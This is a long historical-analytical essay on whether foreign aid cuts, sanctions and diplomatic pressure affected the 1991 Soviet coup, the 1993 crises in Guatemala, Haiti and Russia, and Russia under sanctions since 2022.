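| European Community | $600 million in credits, $500 million in technical assistance | $400 million in emergency food aid |
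| United States | $900 million in promised loans for grain and other crops (no decision yet) | |
| Japan | Assistance including a $350 million loan | |
| Britain | $80 million in technical assistance | |
| Australia | The last $62 million of a credit line | |

Major reached Yeltsin on Tuesday too. Yeltsin broke off to say that tanks were moving towards the building and that he believed he had little time left. He then made four requests, which Major (1991) listed in *Mr Major's Press Conference on Soviet Situation*. He wanted the British to demand Gorbachev's release, telephone contact with Gorbachev, and an independent medical examination to disprove the story that Gorbachev was ill. He also asked for as much public support as possible, but not for sanctions. When a reporter asked whether the West should do more if troops stormed the building, Major said it was "difficult to see what other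 action could be taken".

Yeltsin's view was similar. When Bush asked him for suggestions on Wednesday, he replied that he could see no way to help beyond publicity, moral support and statements, according to the White House's *Telcon with President Boris Yeltsin of the Russian Republic, USSR* (1991). By then it was 3.30 in the afternoon in Moscow, more than six hours after the Defence Ministry had decided to withdraw.

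NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels the same day. They broke off political contact with the plotters, suspended official exchanges and called for postponing the human rights conference due in Moscow in September, which went ahead and produced the Moscow Document. But NATO's *The Situation in the Soviet Union* (1991) begins by welcoming the encouraging news from Moscow. Bush spoke to Gorbachev shortly after noon in Maine. The White House's *Telcon with Boris Yeltsin, President of the Russian Republic, USSR* (1991) records him telling Yeltsin that night that the Russians had stood on the barricades and "all we did was support you".

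On Thursday Bush lifted the hold on economic programmes, but he told reporters that he saw no new economic help for the moment (*Exchange With Reporters in Kennebunkport, Maine*, 1991). Britain, Japan and the European Community ended their freezes the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations Restore Aid*. No freeze had lasted longer than about three days, too short to affect food supplies or the budget.

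### Grain, oil and the missing $100 billion

The threat to cut off money could still have mattered if the plotters believed they could not govern without it. Yegor Gaidar, the economist who directed Russia's economic reforms in 1992, argues in *The Soviet Collapse* that they could not, and traces the dependence on foreign money to farming. From the late 1960s to the late 1980s, the Soviet state bought about 65 million tonnes of home-grown grain a year, with almost no increase, while the urban population grew by some 80 million. Imports filled the gap, and by the late 1980s they were roughly 30 to 40 million tonnes a year.

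Few foreigners wanted Soviet machinery, so the Soviet Union paid for imported grain with oil and gas exports. In September 1985 Saudi Arabia announced that it would no longer hold back its output to protect the oil price. It quadrupled production within six months and the price collapsed, which Gaidar says cost the Soviet Union about $20 billion a year. The Soviet government borrowed to cover the loss, and its foreign debt roughly doubled between 1985 and 1991 to more than $60 billion. In 1989 it tried to arrange a loan from a group of 300 banks, but only five were willing to take part.

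After that the Soviet Union could turn only to Western governments, and Gaidar says Gorbachev needed at least $100 billion from them. Soviet reserves were nearly gone. In the autumn of 1991 officials put the country's gold at about 240 tonnes, worth less than $3 billion, and in November the state foreign trade bank reported that it had run out of hard currency.

Gaidar concludes that the plotters' cause was lost whatever the army did. Even if they had found a division willing to crush the demonstrators, he argues, they could not have fed the cities or quickly borrowed $100 billion from the West. On the second day of the coup, Bush made much the same point about the committee's promises of food, energy and medicine for Soviet citizens, telling reporters, "They can't do it without outside support." The plotters also had no other lender to turn to, unlike the Bolsheviks when Germany and Britain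 broke ranks. The only supporters Bush could name were Libya, Iraq and Cuba.

Gaidar is convincing about the state's finances but less so about how quickly they would have brought down a military-backed government. Western governments were not going to lend Gorbachev $100 billion even without a coup. The items in the table that they suspended or put in doubt total about $2.5 billion, an eighth of what Gaidar says the Soviet Union was losing each year on oil. The measures did not restrict Soviet oil and gas exports. The Europeans continued emergency food aid, and Bush said he did not want to cause starvation. The committee could also have stopped paying the country's foreign debts and spent the money on grain, though suppliers would then have wanted cash.

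The plotters' government might also have rationed food. Gaidar thinks rationing at wartime levels would have finished the Soviet system within a month. Soviet leaders feared the same in 1985, but Stalin had taken grain from starving peasants and stayed in power. Braithwaite expected the economy to go from bad to worse under the plotters, "perhaps after a brief lurch for the better" while people worked harder out of fear. A shortage of money would probably have weakened their government over months or years, while Yeltsin expected tanks within hours.

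### What the plotters and commanders were afraid of

*Bush and the West Acted Admirably* (1991), an opinion article that the Los Angeles Times printed during the coup, took the opposite view to Gaidar's. It argued that the plotters knew they were giving up any hope of large-scale Western aid and acted anyway because they thought the country was about to break up. It added that they would have moved before Germany reunified and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, fell apart if foreign policy had been their concern.

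The plotters' later statements largely support this. Yazov told his interrogators on 22 August that he had joined to stop the signing of the Union Treaty, and two days later he said he regretted bringing shame on the armed forces. According to The Herald's *Putschist accuses Yeltsin and Gorbachev*, Kryuchkov later claimed that the delegation to Foros had given him the impression that Gorbachev would not oppose emergency rule, and he regretted not pressing for Gorbachev's removal. Neither man blamed the coup's failure on the loss of foreign credit, though both were presenting themselves as patriots and would hardly have wanted to admit giving way to Washington.

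The best inside account from the time came from Ivan Laptiev, a senior figure in the Soviet parliament, who talked to the British ambassador for an hour and a half on 22 August. In Braithwaite's *The dog days of the Soviet Union (2)*, Laptiev says the plotters had believed that ordinary people wanted an "iron hand". They began to see they were failing when the crowd kept growing and they could not rely on any Moscow unit to storm the White House. Yeltsin's strike call also had some effect, though few workers had yet walked out.

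Accounts differ on how far the army resisted. Yeltsin told the Russian parliament that many units had come over to him, and Savranskaya writes that key units disobeyed orders and sided with the democrats. The RESDAL study finds that only a few troops changed sides. In its account, commanders at every level were willing to move their forces into position but balked at using them, and Yazov gave up because an attack risked heavy bloodshed and perhaps civil war. That fits the behaviour of Grachev, who helped to plan the assault while promising Yeltsin's side that he would not carry it out. This account is also less flattering to the generals than their own version, which is a reason to believe it.

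These officers were the insiders whom foreign penalties are supposed to deter. Their hesitation spread as deterrence theory predicts, since each could see that the others might not act. But the consequences they had in mind were domestic: a massacre, a civil war, and prosecution if Yeltsin won. None of them is on record as worrying about European credits.

Ruslan Khasbulatov, who chaired the Russian parliament's emergency session on 21 August, said that Western and Eastern European leaders had had "a very significant effect" on the plotters. But the outcome was still uncertain when he spoke, and his side wanted to look as well supported as possible. In the same session, Yeltsin listed the foreign leaders who had telephoned him and said they condemned the coup, but he added that the Muscovites outside had perhaps been decisive. Both speeches are in the National Security Archive's *Emergency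 Session of the Supreme Soviet of the RSFSR* (1991).

At Bush's news conference on Wednesday 21 August, a reporter asked whether the plotters' fear of losing aid could have caused the split among them. Bush said he thought the threat had some impact, but he guessed that they split because some realised sooner than others that they had taken on too much.

### Telephones and radios

Foreign support may have mattered more as encouragement to Yeltsin's side than as a threat to the plotters. When organisers announced on Tuesday that Major had telephoned Yeltsin, the crowd outside the Russian White House cheered. On Wednesday Yeltsin told Bush that the parliament had warmly received the news of American support and that he would try to get Bush's statement out to the public. He also said that mentioning their conversation to the press would do no harm. Laptiev asked the British ambassador to thank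 Major, whose statements had been much better received than Mitterrand's.

Foreign stations also carried news that the committee was trying to suppress. Braithwaite, who was travelling in northern Russia, learned of the coup from the BBC's eight o'clock bulletin, and a BBC correspondent later reported from inside the White House. But Russians with ordinary equipment did most of the organising. Yeltsin's staff used the White House's powerful radio transmitter to send his appeal to most of Russia's regions, and they also spread it by telephone. The committee banned the independent Moscow station Ekho Moskvy on Monday, but it was back on the air on Tuesday. Even the state's evening news showed Yeltsin denouncing the committee. At the plotters' press conference, a journalist asked Yanayev about the strike call and so told millions of viewers about it.

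The telephones kept working because nobody could cut them all off at once. Laptiev told Braithwaite that Soviet officials had several separate networks, including one for the KGB and another for the Central Committee, because the technology was so primitive.

Foreign governments gave little practical help. Early on Wednesday London told its ambassador, Braithwaite, to warn Yeltsin that he might face an attack during the night. Braithwaite easily reached Yeltsin's assistant, who already knew that armoured vehicles were on the move and did not seem very appreciative. Braithwaite admitted that the message had come too late and would not have been much use anyway.

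### Pressure that works over months

Western money had influenced Soviet leaders before August 1991, but slowly. Gaidar argues that Gorbachev could not have used force to keep Eastern Europe's communist governments in power in 1989, because he would have lost any chance of the loans he needed. When Soviet troops killed civilians in Lithuania and Latvia in January 1991, he says, Western governments told Moscow that it could do as it liked but should forget about the $100 billion in loans. By April Gorbachev had turned back towards a settlement with the republics. Khasbulatov thought opinion at home and abroad had pushed him into it.

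That pressure worked on Gorbachev, who wanted Western loans and had time to change course. It also helped provoke the men around him. The settlement with the republics became the Union Treaty, and Yazov had spent the months before the coup attacking reform at home and conciliation abroad.

The January killings also gave the plotters reason to expect that any freeze in aid would be short. The European Community suspended its work on technical assistance after the violence. On 4 March, about seven weeks later, its foreign ministers asked for that work to resume, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard), and approved food aid and credits worth more than £500 million. If the August committee had survived its first week, it might reasonably have hoped for aid to resume by the autumn.

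Aid was just as slow to reach a government that the West liked. Gorbachev returned to office on 22 August with the goodwill of every major lender, but the Soviet Union ran out of hard currency in November. In December the European Community agreed in principle to send another £140 million of food aid urgently and to release the first £350 million of a larger food and medical credit as soon as possible, according to Hansard for 20 December. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist the next day.

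## Russia, Guatemala and Haiti in 1993: one American government, three responses

Boris Yeltsin's Russia inherited the Soviet Union's foreign debts and its almost empty reserves. According to *Russia*, a chapter in the official history of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Yeltsin applied in January 1992 to join the Fund, which lends to governments short of foreign currency. Few large countries have looked so exposed to outside pressure. In September 1993 Yeltsin closed the Russian parliament by decree, and two weeks later he had tanks fire on it.

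In 1993 the Clinton administration responded differently to three seizures of power. It cut off aid to Guatemala in May and backed a United Nations oil embargo on Haiti in June. When Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament in September, the administration urged the Senate to approve more money for Russia. The same officials handled all three cases, so a change of government in Washington cannot explain the difference.

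### Guatemala: thirteen days

On 25 May 1993 Guatemalan radio stations broadcast an address by President Jorge Serrano. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *The collapse of Constitutional order in Guatemala* (1993), he dissolved congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, suspended constitutional rights, and dismissed the attorney general and the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio. He promised elections for a new assembly within 60 days. Police surrounded the newspapers and the homes of the leading judges and legislators. De León Carpio escaped over his roof and went into hiding.

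Serrano had a weak party and faced weeks of student protests and a new corruption accusation. He also thought he could withstand foreign disapproval. Martínez (1993) wrote in *The Coup All Knew Was Coming* that Serrano did not fear embargoes or aid cuts because he had watched them fail in Peru and Haiti.

The State Department announced the next day that its whole $67 million aid programme was at risk. The trade threat was bigger. Some Guatemalan goods entered the United States duty-free, and American labour groups asked Washington to end this preference. The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans and US Put Pressure On President to Restore Democracy* put the exports at some $200 million a year, and local business organisations said that losing the preference could eliminate 100,000 jobs. Washington was already reviewing Guatemala's labour practices, with a decision due around 1 June, so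 it could impose the penalty quickly. The European Community cut off its aid too.

Guatemalan judges resisted from the start. The Constitutional Court, which Serrano had just abolished, ruled against him and ordered the ministers of the interior and defence to help publish the ruling. The electoral tribunal refused to organise the assembly election Serrano wanted. On 1 June (31 May in some accounts) the defence minister, José García Samayoa, announced that Serrano had left office, citing the court's decision. The minister then backed the vice president, Gustavo Espina, who had supported the self-coup.

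Business leaders, unions and politicians allied against Espina. On 4 June the army withdrew its support for him, and the Constitutional Court ruled that his part in the self-coup disqualified him. Congress met the next day. De León Carpio first led the army's preferred candidate by 64 votes to 51, short of the 79 he needed, then won with 106 after his rival withdrew. He took office in the early hours of 6 June.

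### Foreign money and Guatemalan resistance

The judges needed no foreign prompting, but they had no means of enforcing their ruling. *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, attributes its enforcement to social opposition to Serrano and the backing of the army and business. Martínez (1993), in *After the Honeymoon, What Then?*, reports that no demonstration drew more than a couple of thousand people, though, and few Guatemalans would have risked much for a congress they regarded as corrupt.

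The effect of outside pressure is clearest in how businesses behaved. Days after the self-coup, The Christian Science Monitor could not tell whether company owners felt strongly enough to push Serrano, but they soon did. Martínez writes that CACIF, the main business federation, held the real power in the alliance, and that its members worried most about boycotts and losing American trade preferences. Tourism had collapsed and the currency had fallen.

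The Guatemalan army had its own reason to care about opinion abroad: it was fighting a guerrilla movement, the URNG, which won sympathy when foreigners spoke of a military coup. Younger officers calling themselves "The Ethical Officers" sent the press messages claiming that 90 per cent of their colleagues opposed the coup. That figure is impossible to check, but the army was too divided to impose its own candidate.

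Foreign penalties gave business people and officers a reason to abandon Serrano, and the court gave them a legal way to do it. Judging by Peru, the penalties would probably not have been enough on their own. Washington suspended aid there too after Fujimori's self-coup, but Fujimori was popular, the army stood by him, and he placated other governments by holding elections for a new congress. Serrano had no comparable support. Donors restored Guatemala's aid almost as soon as de León Carpio took office, so the country lost little. The threat had worked mostly because people expected larger losses.

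### Haiti: three years

Haiti, the poorest country in the Americas, should have been even easier to pressure. On 30 September 1991 its army, under Lieutenant General Raoul Cédras, overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide, a priest who had won about two thirds of the vote in the presidential election the previous December. In June 1991 the Organization of American States had adopted a rule requiring its members' foreign ministers to meet within ten days of any interruption of democracy. The ministers met promptly and on 8 October urged members to freeze the Haitian government's assets and stop trading with it.

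The resolution did not bind countries outside the organisation, and tankers kept delivering oil from Europe and elsewhere. The United States weakened its own embargo in February 1992 by exempting the assembly plants that American companies used. Goods also came over the land border with the Dominican Republic. Army officers controlled much of the smuggling, and some grew richer from the shortages while poor Haitians lost jobs and paid more for food and fuel.

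Tens of thousands of Haitians fled by boat, and the US Coast Guard intercepted them. In May 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered it to return them without hearing their asylum claims. Clinton criticised the policy as a candidate but kept it as president. The refugees gave Washington a reason to end the crisis, though sending them back reduced the pressure to do so.

On 16 June 1993 the Security Council ordered every UN member to stop selling Haiti oil and arms and to freeze its rulers' funds, with effect from 23 June. On 3 July Cédras signed an agreement at Governors Island in New York harbour. He would retire, Aristide would return on 30 October, and foreign trainers would help to reform the army and police. The UN oil embargo covered nearly all suppliers and produced an agreement within days, after a leaky regional embargo had failed to do so for twenty months.

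The agreement failed because of the order of its steps. The Security Council suspended the sanctions in late August, once Haiti's parliament had confirmed Aristide's choice of prime minister, but Cédras did not have to leave until October. That gave the country time to restock fuel while gunmen attacked Aristide's supporters. On 11 October an American ship, the USS *Harlan County*, reached Port-au-Prince carrying about 200 American and Canadian trainers and engineers. A crowd of armed men on the dock shouted threats about Somalia, where 18 American soldiers had died in a battle the week before. The ship left the next day. Two days later gunmen killed Aristide's justice minister, Guy Malary.

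The sanctions resumed that month, enforced by warships. In May 1994 the Security Council extended them to almost all trade and banned the officers from travelling, but Cédras stayed in power. On 31 July the Council authorised a multinational force to remove him by "all necessary means". Russia voted for the resolution and China abstained, so neither used the veto that would protect its own rulers from such a force. On 18 September former president Jimmy Carter negotiated the officers' departure in Port-au-Prince while American aircraft were already on their way. The troops landed unopposed the next day, and Aristide returned on 15 October.

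A few days later at Harvard, Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, pointed to Haiti and Iraq and said, "At the heart of American power is the threat of force," according to The Harvard Crimson's *US Security Adviser Speaks on Diplomacy* (1994). The threat certainly got Haiti's officers to give up power. Washington took three years to make it, partly because it did not want to send soldiers for Haiti's sake, and the officers had seen a ship turn back from a hostile crowd.

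The people with influence in Guatemala included exporters who could lose their American customers within weeks. Haiti's ruling officers lived off the state and contraband, and they feared losing their army, their freedom or their lives if Aristide returned. Haiti was poorer but no easier to pressure, because the people hurt by the pressure had no say over the officers.

### Decree 1400

Yeltsin's quarrel with his parliament began before Clinton took office. Russian voters had elected the Congress of People's Deputies in 1990, and the Congress chose a smaller standing legislature, the Supreme Soviet. The parliament made Yeltsin its chairman, and he defended it against the coup of August 1991. That autumn it gave him emergency powers for economic reform. Yeltsin's deputy prime minister, Yegor Gaidar, freed most prices on 2 January 1992, and the price level rose about tenfold. Many deputies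 who had voted for the powers turned against the reforms. Two of Yeltsin's allies from 1991, the speaker Ruslan Khasbulatov and the vice president Alexander Rutskoy, led the opposition.

In March 1993 Yeltsin announced on television that he was taking special powers. Valery Zorkin, chairman of the Constitutional Court, called it "the attempt to carry out a coup", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Yeltsin's Gamble Puts Him on Shaky Ground*. Yeltsin retreated, and an attempt to impeach him fell 72 votes short. On 25 April he won a referendum on whether voters trusted him.

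He had also tested opinion abroad in March by warning Western governments that he might dissolve the Congress. Clinton responded by publicly calling him "a genuine democrat" and promising support for as long as Yeltsin was president. The Los Angeles Times, in *Clinton Messages His Support for Yeltsin*, took this to mean that Clinton would back him even if he carried out the threat. So six months before the decree, Yeltsin had good reason to expect no penalty from Washington.

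On 21 September Yeltsin signed Decree 1400, which dissolved the Congress and the Supreme Soviet, called elections to a new parliament for 11 and 12 December and let him rule by decree until then. Under the constitution, a president who tried to dissolve the elected parliament lost office. That night the Supreme Soviet declared Yeltsin's presidency over and swore in Rutskoy, and the Constitutional Court found the decree unconstitutional. The full Congress then met in the parliament building, the White House, and voted almost unanimously to remove Yeltsin, though his side disputed that enough deputies were present.

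For a time Russia had two presidents issuing orders, but only Yeltsin's had any effect. The defence, interior and security ministers stayed with him. The central bank had answered to parliament, but its head, Viktor Gerashchenko, announced that it would "act like an army" and take orders from the president. The authorities cut off electricity and telephones to the White House, the parliament building, and later ringed it with police and barbed wire.

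On Sunday 3 October a crowd broke through the cordon around parliament. Armed supporters of parliament seized the mayor's offices and attacked the television centre, where dozens of people died. Yeltsin needed the army. His defence minister, Pavel Grachev, had balked at attacking the parliament building in August 1991, but this time he agreed, after talks with Yeltsin at three in the morning at which, he later said, "we drank a little". He ordered a tank to fire through particular windows. The National Security Archive has published his interview among its documents on the crisis.

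The official toll was 147 dead and 372 injured, but eyewitnesses spoke of far more, according to a 2013 Carnegie Endowment article. Yeltsin told Clinton the next day that 39 people had died on his side. When an interviewer suggested to Grachev that 200 to 400 had died in the assault, he answered, "many, in short".

### "Business as usual plus"

Yeltsin sent his foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, to tell four Western ambassadors about the decree. Clinton telephoned as soon as Yeltsin had finished his speech. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1993) shows that Clinton had already decided to issue a statement of support but wanted to hear Yeltsin's assessment first. He next asked whether the army and security services were on Yeltsin's side. He then mentioned that the Senate would vote that week on $2.5 billion in aid for Russia and the other former Soviet states, and said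 it would help if he could tell senators that the elections would be free and fair. Yeltsin promised that they would be. He also said that nobody had kept his opponents from the press and that he wanted no bloodshed "in any circumstances".

In May Clinton's administration had condemned Serrano's "illegitimate course of action" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Guatemala's Suspension of Democratic Rule Follows Precedent Set by Peru's Fujimori*). Now Clinton said in his *Statement on the Situation in Russia* (1993) that Yeltsin had chosen to let the people decide, "and I support him fully".

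Officials explained the policy to reporters the next afternoon, calling it "business as usual plus" (White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials*, 1993). Clinton had written to the leaders of the G-7, the group of large industrial democracies, asking them to support the reformers publicly. The State Department had instructed several hundred diplomatic posts to rally other governments. Nearly all of those governments backed Yeltsin. The only exception the officials named was China, whose statement they described as noncommittal. Aid would continue without delay and might speed up.

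When a reporter asked whether the administration thought Yeltsin was right to dissolve the parliament, one official said it had taken no position. Another, asked whether the administration supported what Yeltsin did, said, "The short answer to that, of course, is yes," and added that legality was a matter for the Russian people. But Russia's Constitutional Court had ruled on the legality of the dissolution the night before.

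Clinton did ask for restraint. At the end of September, Kozyrev told him at the White House that Yeltsin did not intend to storm the parliament and would avoid force unless its gunmen attacked (Los Angeles Times, *Force Will Be Avoided, Yeltsin Assures Clinton*). When the fighting began, Clinton (1993) blamed Yeltsin's opponents and said that the United States could not be seen to waver. European leaders also backed Yeltsin. The British prime minister said that he deserved "the support of all democrats" (Major, 1993, *Mr Major's Statement on the Situation in Russia*). The European Community's foreign ministers issued a statement of support at their meeting on 4 and 5 October, and a member of the House of Lords later asked whether it covered the closing of newspapers and the suspension of the court (Hansard, 1993).

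By the time Clinton called on 5 October to congratulate Yeltsin, Rutskoy and Khasbulatov were in prison. Yeltsin had forced out the prosecutor general and would suspend the Constitutional Court. Clinton did not ask about the dead. When he asked about press freedom, the interpreter told him there would be no restrictions. Lake later wrote to Clinton that the interpreter had mistranslated Yeltsin, who had been talking about the elections, and that Yeltsin's government had banned many opposition newspapers. Clinton wrote on the memo that the 5th "wasn't the time" to raise the issue.

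Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited Moscow later that month. He pressed Kozyrev about the banned newspapers but got no definite answer. He told Yeltsin that Clinton admired his "superb handling" of the crisis. In public he said that the United States "does not easily support the suspension of parliaments" but that the times were extraordinary, a remark that The Nation quoted with some scorn in *Yeltsin's Elections*.

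American diplomats in Moscow disagreed among themselves. The ambassador, Thomas Pickering, had advised Washington that it had "no choice" but to back Yeltsin. Years later he still argued that a defeat for Yeltsin would probably have led to an attempt to restore communism and a long civil conflict. His deputy, James Collins, warned Christopher that the draft constitution was "half-baked", that even reformers worried about how much power it gave the president, and that Moscow police were rounding up people from Central Asia and the Caucasus. In an account published by ADST, an American oral history archive for diplomats, another embassy official, Wayne Merry, objected that Russians had elected the parliament too and that American support for Yeltsin was uncritical.

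### The loan that Russia did not get

Russia did lose one large sum that autumn, a $1.5 billion IMF loan. The IMF had approved a first loan of the same size in June 1993 but then held back the second for months. The Moscow Times reported in *IMF and Russia Sign Loan Deal* that Russia had missed its inflation targets.

The timing supports that explanation. On 2 September, almost three weeks before the decree, IMF staff cut the size of their next mission to Moscow and told it not to discuss new money until the government took its existing promises more seriously. On 22 September American officials said that they had not asked the IMF to do anything different because of the crisis, and still hoped for the second loan by December. No lender made the loan depend on reopening the parliament, lifting the newspaper bans or restoring the court.

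Some American officials wanted the Fund to be more generous. After Yeltsin's party did badly in the December elections, Vice President Al Gore criticised the Fund's conditions as too harsh, and Strobe Talbott, Clinton's chief adviser on Russia, said that the country needed "less shock and more therapy". The Fund and the Russian government agreed terms in March 1994, and the Fund approved the money on 20 April. John Odling-Smee, who ran the Fund's Russian work, concluded in *The IMF and Russia in the 1990s* (2006) that the Fund's influence on Russian policy was modest and that the G-7's concerns weakened its bargaining position. Russian officials could see that the Fund's largest shareholders did not want Yeltsin to fail.

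The delay also roughly suggests what a political suspension of the same size would have done. Yeltsin's government went without $1.5 billion for about half a year and stayed in power, printing money to cover its deficit. Western governments had fewer other payments to stop than their announcements implied. The G-7 had announced $43.4 billion for Russia in April 1993, but that total included aid already delivered, conditional loans, and money that no government had yet budgeted.

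Cutting off aid would have sent a political message that the IMF's delay did not. Yeltsin presented himself as the West's partner. If Washington, Bonn and London had all condemned the decree, ministers and generals deciding between two presidents on 21 September might have hesitated. Nobody can know whether they would have, because those governments announced their support while the choice was still open. Congress approved the $2.5 billion before the end of the month.

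### The argument over the word

Russians still disagree about whether this was a self-coup. Yeltsin's defenders start with the April referendum, in which about two thirds of those voting supported early parliamentary elections. American officials cited this result as a mandate on 22 September. They did not mention that the Constitutional Court had required a majority of all registered voters on that question, and that only about 43 per cent had voted yes.

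Yeltsin's side also had a fair complaint about the constitution. It dated from 1978, and the deputies had amended it hundreds of times, so the legislature could rewrite the rules of its contest with the president whenever it had the votes. Neither side could lawfully force an election on the other. Time's *Now Who Rules Russia* noted that Yeltsin had tried for 18 months to work within that constitution. He held the December elections and accepted the result, though his supporters' party won 15 per cent of the vote and Vladimir Zhirinovsky's nationalists won 23. The opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza, in *20 years under Putin*, rejects the view that Russia's slide into authoritarian rule started in 1993.

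The text of the constitution, the court's ruling and the parliament's own election all count against Yeltsin's legal case. *Los orígenes del sistema político ruso* (de Andrés Sanz, 2003) calls the decree a presidential self-coup, and the Carnegie Endowment article calls the whole episode a coup d'état. The violence of 3 October does not help his case, since he had issued the decree twelve days before. He then weakened it by jailing his rivals, silencing the court and holding a referendum on a constitution that gave the president most of the power.

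The defence is an argument that the decree was justified, perhaps even necessary, which does not make it lawful. Yeltsin closed an elected parliament without the power to do so, as Serrano had done in May. Both men offered the excuse of a corrupt or obstructive legislature and promised early elections, and each man's constitutional court ruled against him. Yeltsin was more popular and had a better claim to be breaking a genuine deadlock. That might have justified a milder response from Washington, but it hardly explains why Washington froze aid to Guatemala and gave Yeltsin a congratulatory telephone call.

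### What Washington wanted from Yeltsin

Christopher had told Clinton in the spring that Russia's transformation was the "toughest and most important foreign policy problem" of his presidency, according to RFE/RL's *'We're In This With You'*. Much of the problem was nuclear. The Soviet breakup had left nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. Washington wanted the weapons in the other three countries moved to Russia and many of them dismantled, but in September 1993 Ukraine's had not yet been moved. Washington also needed Moscow's cooperation to carry out the START treaty and keep bomb-grade uranium from thieves and smugglers.

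Russian troops were still in Eastern Europe and the Baltic states. In a call about two weeks before the decree, Yeltsin told Clinton that he would withdraw his soldiers from Poland the following week, and from Latvia and Estonia once those countries protected their Russian minorities. He reported progress with Ukraine on its missiles and promised to press the Serbs over the war in Yugoslavia. He mentioned "a bit of fighting with the parliament" only at the end, and Clinton replied, "We will be pulling for you."

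The parliament, by contrast, had declared that summer that the Ukrainian port of Sevastopol was a Russian city. A government led by Rutskoy and Khasbulatov might have slowed the withdrawals, reopened the question of the border with Ukraine and abandoned market reform. Savranskaya and Sarotte (2018) conclude in *The Clinton-Yeltsin Relationship in Their Own Words* that the White House came to see Yeltsin as irreplaceable. That view rested partly on what Yeltsin told Clinton about his opponents, whom he called communists and then fascists. The officials briefing reporters on 22 September knew of no contact with the parliament's leaders since the decree.

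In Guatemala, the United States had a replacement it could welcome. De León Carpio was well known at the US embassy, and nothing the United States wanted from Guatemala depended on Serrano. Haiti had an elected president in exile, though some American officials distrusted him and Clinton hesitated for more than a year to use force on his behalf. The United States had little to lose by punishing either country's rulers. Punishing Yeltsin would have put the weapons, the troop withdrawals and the reforms at risk, and the United States saw no other leader it preferred.

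Lake had set out the general rule on the day of Yeltsin's decree. In a speech reported by the Los Angeles Times (1993), he proposed replacing the Cold War aim of containing communism with the "enlargement" of democracy. He said the administration would pursue enlargement cautiously, and only where it coincided with American economic and military interests.

Clinton got much of what he wanted. Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to give up its nuclear weapons, and the last Russian troops left Latvia and Estonia that August. Russia kept the constitution that Collins had called half-baked. In the autumn of 1999 Yeltsin told Clinton that he had chosen Vladimir Putin to inherit the powers it gave the president, and Clinton seems to have accepted the choice as another guarantee of stability.

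## Russia since 2022: the heaviest sanctions on a large economy, and a mutiny

In 1993 Western governments worried that withholding money would weaken the Russian president, but from February 2022 they withheld it in order to weaken his successor, Vladimir Putin. They were responding to the invasion of Ukraine, not a coup, and all major Western governments continued to treat Putin's government as the government of Russia. But no great power has faced heavier economic pressure in recent decades, so the sanctions give a rough idea of the most that other states could do to an illegal government in a great power.

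### What the senders did

Within days of the invasion on 24 February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze the reserves that Russia's central bank kept with them, roughly half of its total. The frozen assets come to about €260 billion, more than two thirds of them in the EU, according to *EU sanctions against Russia*, a summary by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The US and its allies also began cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange cross-border payments.

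Other measures followed over four years. According to the Council of the EU's *EU sanctions against Russia*, the bloc's bans cover 54 per cent of what it exported to Russia in 2021 and 58 per cent of what it imported. Export controls ban sales of advanced chips, aircraft parts and oil-refining equipment, but food and medicine are exempt. The EU forbids dealings with more than 100 Russian banks. Travel bans and asset freezes apply to almost 3,000 people and organisations, including Putin, ministers, governors and tycoons such as Roman Abramovich.

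The countries imposing sanctions were most cautious about energy. The EU stopped buying seaborne Russian crude only in December 2022 and refined products in February 2023. European shippers could still carry Russian crude to other countries if it sold for no more than a set price, at first $60 a barrel. In July 2026 the EU held this cap at $44 as part of a new sanctions package. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions* called the package "watered-down".

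The Security Council ordered none of these sanctions, since Russia could veto any such resolution. China, India and Turkey therefore had no legal duty to join them.

### Forecasts and results

In April 2022 the IMF expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year, and warned that the fall could double if the West cut off Russian energy (bne IntelliNews' *IMF cuts Russia's growth outlook to -8.5% in 2022*). The World Bank forecast a fall of 11.2 per cent (Interfax's *World Bank sees Russian GDP shrinking 11.2%, investment falling 17% in 2022*). The table compares the World Bank's forecasts with the official results.

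| Year | World Bank forecast, April 2022 (%) | Official growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −11.2 | −1.2 |
| 2023 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 2024 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | none | 1.0 |
| 2026 | none | 0.8 (first nine months) |

On the World Bank's forecasts, Russian output in 2024 would have been about 9.5 per cent below its 2021 level. On official figures, it was nearly 7 per cent above that level (2022 and 2023 results from Itskhoki and Ribakova, *The Economics of Sanctions*, 2024; 2024 result from The Moscow Times, *IMF Slashes Russia's 2026 Growth Forecast to 0.8%*, 2026). Growth then slowed to 1 per cent in 2025 (Interfax, *IMF raises Russian 2026 GDP growth forecast 0.3 pp to 1.1%*, 2026). Putin told investors that it was 0.8 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 (Xinhua, *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026*, 2026).

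In the first weeks, Russians queued to empty their accounts, even at Sberbank, the largest state-controlled bank, and the rouble plunged. The central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent, restricted the movement of money abroad, and lost $38.8 billion of reserves in five weeks. But by April the markets were calming. Itskhoki and Ribakova give much of the credit to preparation. Western governments had imposed milder sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the Kremlin spent the next eight years cutting debt, saving oil money and building its own payment system.

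High energy prices also helped Russia withstand the sanctions. Prices soared in 2022 while the sanctioning countries were still debating an oil ban, and Russia earned $238 billion more from abroad than it spent there. That surplus was over twice its previous record and equal to nearly four fifths of its frozen reserves.

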